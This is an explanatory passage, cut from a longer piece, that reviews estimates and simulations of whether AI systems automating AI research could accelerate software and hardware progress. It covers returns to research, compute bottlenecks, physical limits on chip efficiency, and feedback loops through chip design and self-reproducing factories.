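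In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The same formula gives a limit of about 2-fold with σ at 0.5. A commenter objected that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson accepted this as good evidence that σ is not far below 1 when the input is raw computing power, but thought it was weaker evidence if the input is nearly full-size experiments.

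### Two conditions for acceleration

All these estimates of r assume that AI can do the researchers' whole job. In October 2026, Tadepalli published estimates for the period before AI can do so. They cover two kinds of progress, which Tadepalli calls efficiency and capability. Efficiency improves when AI systems do their existing research tasks with less computing power, and capability improves when they take over tasks that only people could do. Growth can accelerate on fixed chips only if both improve fast enough.

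For each kind of progress there is a ratio that must exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the familiar r:

growth of efficiency / growth of research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

These are continuously compounded annual rates, equivalent to 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight in the efficiency figure to the estimate for running language models. He divides the rest equally among the pretraining estimate by Ho and colleagues, the image-recognition estimate, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that does not depend on scale, which is only about 1.09-fold a year.

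The capability returns are

rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research staff] = 3.45

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. Halving the share of tasks that only humans can do raises the maximum research the same staff could support nearly sixfold, because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain.

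There is no public list of all AI research tasks and which of them machines can do, so Tadepalli had to infer how fast the human-only share is shrinking. The calculation has three steps:

1. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in terms of how long a skilled person would need. In figures from January 2026, this "time horizon" had doubled every 131 days since 2023.
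2. Software accounts for an estimated 46% of that growth. The rest came from more computing power for training, which a fixed stock of chips would not provide.
3. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do all tasks shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. On the estimated distribution of task lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

Together, these figures imply that better software alone removes about 69% of the remaining human-only work every year. That seems very fast, and the estimate depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The capability returns would be about 1.4 if Tadepalli had fitted the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour, or if σ were 0 instead of 0.61. With both changes, they would drop to about 0.5.

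METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with a clear scope and automatic scoring. AI may handle a four-hour task in the test suite long before it can handle most four-hour tasks in a laboratory.

#### What 49% means

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew values for all the inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
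| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws that met both conditions, using ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. It is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and Tadepalli warns against reading it that way. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, especially as the central estimate for efficiency is so close to 1. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

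The simulation also assumes that its model is correct. The model uses computing power only to run AI researchers, so a shortage of experiments cannot slow them down. If such a shortage matters, the 49% estimate is too high. The estimate could also be too low, because the model counts better judgement about which experiments to run only as efficiency, and so leaves out an explosion driven by AI with far better research judgement than people have.

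Efficiency was the weaker of the two kinds of progress in 80% of draws. Uncertainty about its growth rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

### How much AI helps research now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues took a more direct approach by asking how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly more capable. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

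In their calculation, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × research gained per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set r at 1, assuming that efficiency and research input have both been tripling every year. They set the last term at 6.5, meaning that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point has to make research about 15% more productive.

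Recent progress falls short of that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

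Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the true value even further below 15%. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the benefit of each new point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

The conclusion also depends on r. If r were 1.89, the language-model estimate, instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and the observed 9% would exceed it. If r were 0.83, the chess estimate, the threshold would rise to about 19%. So this calculation cannot resolve the dispute over r, because it takes r as an input.

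METR tested more directly whether additional AI labour keeps producing results by giving AI agents increasing budgets to speed up NanoGPT training, the task used in the programmers' competition. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. At least on this task, running more copies of the AI was a poor substitute for human researchers.

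### Why the two studies disagree

Tadepalli's central estimates meet both conditions for acceleration, while Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress is still below the threshold. The two studies use similar values of r, 1.07 in one and 1 in the other, so r does not explain the difference.

The results differ mainly because the studies concern different times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback over roughly the past year and a half, when people still did much of the research. Tadepalli's conditions describe where growth eventually leads if AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent rate. Both can be true because the feedback strengthens as AI supplies more of the research labour. If AI supplies only a tenth of that labour, a 1% gain in efficiency adds only about 0.1% to the total, but it adds almost 1% once AI supplies nearly all of it.

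They also estimate AI's contribution from different evidence. Tadepalli infers it from test results, which have improved very quickly, while Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports about their own work, in which the benefit has grown more slowly. If the tests exaggerate how much real research AI can take over, Tadepalli's capability returns are too high. If companies need time to reorganise their work around new models, the engineers' reports may understate what current AI will eventually contribute.

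Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the growth of research input from both staff and experimental computing power, whereas Tadepalli uses staff alone. With the combined measure, Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns would drop from 1.07 to 0.80, and the efficiency condition would fail.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Companies could provide some of the missing numbers without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024. These figures would show whether efficiency has been growing faster than total research input.

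If researchers and computing power keep growing together, spending records alone cannot separate their effects. To separate them, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing power. Suppose doubling a team's researchers speeds up progress by 10%, doubling its computing power by 60%, and doubling both by 80%. Computing power would then be the main limit, and a data centre with fixed chips would gain little from more AI researchers.

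Such a trial would be expensive. Companies could reduce the cost by varying the number of AI agents instead of people, or they could ask research managers what they would expect from twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be less reliable than a trial, but managers could draw on experience that outsiders lack.

Another proposed trial would give researchers AI models of different ability and compare how much the researchers achieve. The measured effect would replace the engineers' own estimates in the 9% calculation.

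Epoch AI suggests repeating Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with larger training runs and testing how quickly software improves when researchers are short of computing power. If most innovations still helped when the size of training runs stayed the same, past efficiency growth would be a better guide to progress on fixed hardware.

None of these trials would show directly how fast ideas get harder to find, because each would cover only a short period. The closest test would be to keep a group's chips unchanged while AI did a growing share of its research, and record how long each doubling of efficiency took. Acceleration might still be hard to detect. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the fifth doubling would take only about 24% less time than the first, and a single lucky discovery could produce a difference that large.

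## Simulations and physical limits: how fast and how far efficiency could rise

The research equation puts no limit on efficiency, but real chips and software have limits. Researchers can include a limit in simulations to estimate how far and how fast AI systems could raise the efficiency of a fixed stock of chips. Engineers can estimate the limit for chips fairly well, but the limit for software is mostly a guess.

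### The limit for chips

A computer that adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the answer has lost information, because 7 could also have come from 2 and 5. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. For one bit, the minimum is

kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

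Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) applies this principle to arithmetic. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses about eight bits. Forethought assumes ten, to cover intermediate steps. On that assumption, a chip could do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips do roughly 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 22 doublings.

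Chips of the present kind would stop improving much sooner. Their transistors need extra energy so that random heat does not flip them, and they also spend energy charging the wires that carry data. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up both costs for an ideal chip (CMOS is the standard way of building processors):

energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + energy to charge the wires

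They drew a value for each quantity at random from a range. A switch might take between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, for example, and a 4-bit operation might need between 30 and 3,000 switches. In the middle of the ranges, switching and wiring each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. The central estimate of efficiency was 207 times that of Nvidia's H100.

That is 7.7 doublings, with a one-standard-deviation range of 5.4 to 10. Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace the 7.7 doublings would take about 21 years. Chipmakers have already achieved a little of this gain, since the newer B200 does about 1.5 times as much work per watt as the H100, by Epoch AI's figures.

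The 207-fold figure depends on engineering judgement as well as on a physical law, Landauer's principle. In theory, transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues took 0.1 volts as the lowest practical value. Because the energy used in the wires rises with the square of the voltage, that choice raises the minimum wiring energy almost eightfold. Their estimate is also optimistic in one respect, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. In current machines, fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation.

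Other kinds of computer might exceed these limits. The 207-fold estimate leaves out optical and analogue chips, and both estimates leave out reversible computing, in which each step keeps enough information to be undone. A reversible computer does not have to erase its intermediate results, so Landauer's minimum would not apply to them. Nobody has shown that such machines can do useful work on a large scale.

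Energy also limits how much computing a fixed budget can buy. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free but no more energy-efficient, the same $33,000 would buy only 11 times as much computing, because all the money would go on electricity.

### The limit for software

A fixed stock of chips can store only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. This argument proves there is a limit but doesn't show how far away it is.

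Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, compares AI with the human brain to estimate how far efficiency could rise. A person's brain does perhaps 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI system able to do all AI research takes about 10²⁸ operations, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient than a person. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range from 100 to 1 million for this gap.

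They then ask how much better than the brain a learning system could be. Their list has seven possible gains, including these:

- The brain sees very little data for its size, which might cost it a factor of 10 to 100,000.
- Better teaching material might help by a factor of 3 to 300.
- Algorithms free of biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain, might gain a factor of 3 to 100.

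Multiplying the low values of all seven gains gives about 10⁴, and the high values give about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10¹⁰ in case some gains overlap. Altogether, software could improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶, or 20 to 53 doublings. In its note on physical limits, Forethought estimates 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹². The estimates differ mainly because Forethought's note assumes a larger first training run.

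| Limit | Room to improve | Doublings | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips of the present kind | About 200-fold | 8 | Physics and engineering judgement |
| Any chip that erases bits | About 3 million-fold | 22 | Physics, with a guess at bits erased per operation |
| Software for AI training | 10⁶- to 10¹⁶-fold | 20 to 53 | Comparison with the brain and guesswork |

In the software row, Davidson and Houlden project far beyond any gain that has been measured. The largest they found in the historical record was 100-fold in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. The estimated room for improvement also depends on how much computing power developers need to train the first system. If they needed ten times as much, the estimate would grow tenfold, even though the best possible program would be the same.

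Training efficiency also differs from running efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a data centre can run. According to Davidson and Houlden, a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models only two to four times more efficient to run. Forty doublings of training efficiency would then give between 20 and 40 doublings of running efficiency. They also expect much of the potential gain to come as greater ability from the same training computation, because some tasks will always need a minimum of computing power.

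The number of efficiency doublings left determines how much growth can accelerate. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, eight doublings would raise the growth rate by only 74%, while forty would raise it 16-fold. On a fixed number of chips, better hardware alone could not speed up progress much within the present technology, so a dramatic acceleration would have to come mainly from software.

### A simulation with fixed computing power

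Davidson and Houlden use their estimate of the software limit in a simulation that holds computing power constant, so all progress comes from better software. The simulation begins when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast.

Research needs thinking and experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. If α is the weight of thinking, the growth rate of software is proportional to

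A^(αλ − β)

The returns to research are then r = αλ/β, which already allows for the fixed supply of experiments. The central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so r starts at 1.2. (Davidson and Houlden reached 1.2 by starting from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and making five adjustments, which first raised it to 4.)

The simulations include the limit by lowering r by the same amount each time software doubles, until r reaches zero at the limit. After half of those doublings, r is half its starting value.

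The results are in years of overall AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of that progress and additional computing power the other half. So three years of progress in one year, on fixed chips, means six years' worth of software improvements. They drew the inputs at random many times:

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
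|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% of draws | 41% of draws |
| At least 10 years | 18% of draws | 12% of draws |

By their conversion, three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

#### What drives the result

The next table shows how much progress the model gives in the first year when one input moves to the end of its range and the others stay at their medians. The figures come from applying the published equations and are not in the paper. They count each year of overall progress as eight software doublings, because Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months and supplied half of all progress.

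| Input | Range (median) | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times (8) | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 (1.2) | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Distance to the limit | 6 to 16 years of progress (11) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Gain from parallel research, αλ | 0.15 to 0.6 (0.3) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The initial speed-up and r matter most. At the medians, most of the progress comes from the initial speed-up. If software improved eight times as fast as before but never accelerated, the first year would bring four years of progress. The feedback adds only 0.4 years. Growth accelerates for about 15 doublings and then slows. At its peak, software is improving a third faster than at the start.

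The 57% is not the probability of superexponential growth, because some draws reach three years of progress within a year even with r below 1, when a large initial speed-up fades slowly. In other draws, growth accelerates but starts too slowly to get that far in a year.

The evidence for the eightfold speed-up is thin. When asked how much such a workforce would speed up overall progress, five AI researchers gave answers from 2 to 20 times. Their average answer implies a tenfold speed-up for software, while their separate estimates for each source of improvement imply a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

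In the table, the distance to the limit has a fairly small effect, but how r falls as software approaches the limit matters a great deal. If r stayed at 1.2 until software was very close to the limit, each doubling would take about 3% less time than the last, and all 11 years of progress would fit into ten and a half months. With the steady decline that Davidson and Houlden assume, the first full year brings only 4.4 years of progress. They say their assumption could easily be wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse far from the limit or stay high until software reaches it.

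They also tried two variations. In one, developers must train new models from scratch, and each time progress doubles in speed, they use some of the efficiency gains to halve training time. The results barely changed. In the other, AI takes over research gradually over five years. The share of draws with at least ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, presumably because this version starts further from the limit and with a higher r.

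Neither variation sets a minimum length for a round of research. At the medians, software initially doubles every 11 days, although training a leading model takes about three months. With r at the top of its range, software in the equations doubles about every 20 minutes at the fastest point, which is too short for any laboratory to train and test a new system. Ord's work on generation time suggests that such draws exaggerate the later stages of an explosion.

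#### How to read the percentages

Like Tadepalli's 49%, the 57% depends on the chosen ranges. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. It is most useful for showing what a given outcome would require. For instance, to get ten years of progress in one year, the limit must be at least ten years of progress away, and returns must stay high for most of that distance.

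Running the simulation does not test whether its equations are right. If experiments and thinking are harder to substitute for each other than the simulation assumes, a fixed supply of experiments would eventually prevent acceleration. The model also does not represent training data separately, though *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists it, along with experimental computing power, as something that could slow software progress.

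Another assumption is that a large enough number of weaker researchers can replace a stronger one. Davidson and Houlden convert an increase in ability into the number of additional copies that would be equally useful. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

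Better data could improve some of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues say the returns to research, r, still need to be measured outside periods of steady growth. Existing estimates mostly come from periods when efficiency and research effort both grew at fairly constant rates, but the simulation applies r to a period when neither does.

### When chips improve as well

Holding computing power constant leaves out a feedback loop that a data centre could have. If AI systems design better chips as well as better software, and the owner replaces worn-out chips with the new designs, both improvements raise efficiency on the same number of machines.

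To see how the two combine, write the efficiency of the whole system as software efficiency times chip efficiency. Suppose that each 1% rise in this product supplies enough research to eventually raise software efficiency by r₁% and chip efficiency by r₂%. The product then rises by (r₁ + r₂)%, so growth accelerates if

r₁ + r₂ > 1

With r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 0.5, neither kind of research could sustain acceleration alone, but together they turn each 1% gain into another 1.2%.

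Davidson, Halperin and colleagues generalise this idea to a network of research fields. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Their six-year path to a singularity needs only 5% automation outside software research. An example with invented numbers shows how that can be enough. Suppose software research has an r of 0.7. Chip research has an r of 5, close to the estimate from Moore's law, but AI does only 5% of it, so a 1% rise in AI research raises chip efficiency by 0.25%. The technological loop then returns 0.95% (0.7% plus 0.25%) for each 1%, and growth slows. If the additional output also pays for research that adds another 0.1%, the total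 is 1.05%, and growth accelerates.

The example treats human and AI work as fairly good substitutes. If they are not, the 95% of chip research that people still do could limit overall progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The speed of automation is therefore a crucial assumption, and few data exist on it outside software.

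Feedback between organisations works similarly. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that companies share can make the AI industry accelerate even when no single company could accelerate alone. A data centre measured in isolation might therefore appear to be below the threshold for acceleration even if the industry is above it.

With a fixed number of chips, the technological loop remains, but the economic loop loses most of its force.

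### How likely is each feedback loop to be enough?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, makes better chips or makes more of them. The table gives the paper's estimates of how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration on its own once AI does all the work in it.

| What AI improves | What can stay fixed | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
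|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The chips themselves | Training a new model, about three months | 50% |
| Chip technology | The number of chip factories | Fitting new technology into factories and making new chips, many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Nothing | Building factories, years | 80% |

These percentages are judgements, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). For software, they put r at about 1 or slightly above, so the chance of acceleration is close to even.

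For chips, they start from an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research. Counting only the thinking, which they take to be 60% of the inputs, lowers r to 3. They then double it to 6 because more computing power lets developers run more AI researchers and train better ones. They reduce it to about 4 because improvements become harder to find. Experts who think the present technology is close to its limits persuaded them to be even more cautious.

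The 65% may be too high if the number of chip factories is fixed, because the adjustments do not remove what new factories contributed to the r of 5.

Chip production has the highest probability because it depends least on new ideas. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots they can build, so an r of 1 needs no technical progress, and any improvement in the robots pushes r above 1. Scarce raw materials could bring r back down.

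Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. If the three judgements were independent, the chance that at least one loop accelerated by itself would already be 96.5%. The 90% estimate is lower because the same problem could weaken every loop. For example, if research depends mostly on slow physical tests, cleverer AI would help little with software, chips or factories. All the figures exclude the effects of regulation and other deliberate limits.

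These estimates and both simulations share an author, Tom Davidson, and rely on closely related equations, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also describe a "bumpy" scenario. AI systems improve software quickly on existing chips, but progress slows after roughly a thousandfold gain. Growth speeds up again only later, when AI can also improve chips and build more of them. The fixed stock of chips would therefore support a short explosion but not lasting acceleration.

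### Factories that build factories

Letting the stock of machines grow raises the limit. Forethought estimates that AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Chips could then use 300,000 times as much energy as they do now, which adds 18 doublings to those available from better software and chips.

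How fast the stock of machines could grow depends on how quickly machines can reproduce themselves. Suppose machines worth $1 million can build $1 million of new machines a year, while 10% of the stock wears out. If new machines started work at once, the stock would double about every nine months. If each took six months to install, it would double about every 13 months. Delays matter more as machines get more productive. Doubling the amount each machine builds would raise the growth rate from 90% to 190% a year (continuously compounded) without the delay, but only from 63% to 107% with it.

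The US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it uses. One can use these to estimate how fast a whole economy could reproduce itself if robots and AI did all the work using today's methods. If all output went into new machines and buildings, the economy could double about every 1.2 years with factories running at the pace manufacturers could sustain in a national emergency, or every nine months with factories running around the clock. These figures allow for harder mining, cleaner energy and construction delays. If people consumed a substantial part of the output, the doubling times would rise to roughly 2.2 years and 1.2 years.

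This calculation reverses the fixed-capital case. The number of machines grows while their efficiency stays the same, which produces fast exponential growth. The economy in the calculation also has a far larger share of mining and heavy manufacturing than today's, and it would take years to build.

If the stock of chips can grow, an r modestly below 1 limits AI researchers much less. With r at 0.8 (λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5), efficiency eventually grows four times as fast as the stock, so if the stock doubled every 1.2 years, efficiency would double about every 3.6 months.

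Growth can accelerate if efficiency in the factories rises as well. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that a larger economy also produces more innovation, so doubling machines and automated labour more than doubles output.

Even with unlimited labour, chip production could grow more slowly than the rest of industry. Chip factories depend on a few very complex tools, and engineers need time to get a new production process working reliably.

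Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical expansion will begin later than the acceleration in AI research and go more slowly, because physical jobs are more varied and much harder to collect data on, and because AI technology has been improving faster than robotics. In the first stage it describes, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

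Even very capable AI systems that do research might not speed up physical technology much. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes very rapid progress in AI as quite plausible once AI systems do all AI research, but expresses less confidence that a shortage of skilled workers is the main thing holding back other technologies. If engineers also have to wait for materials, prototypes and tests, AI systems could keep improving their own software while factories changed much more slowly.
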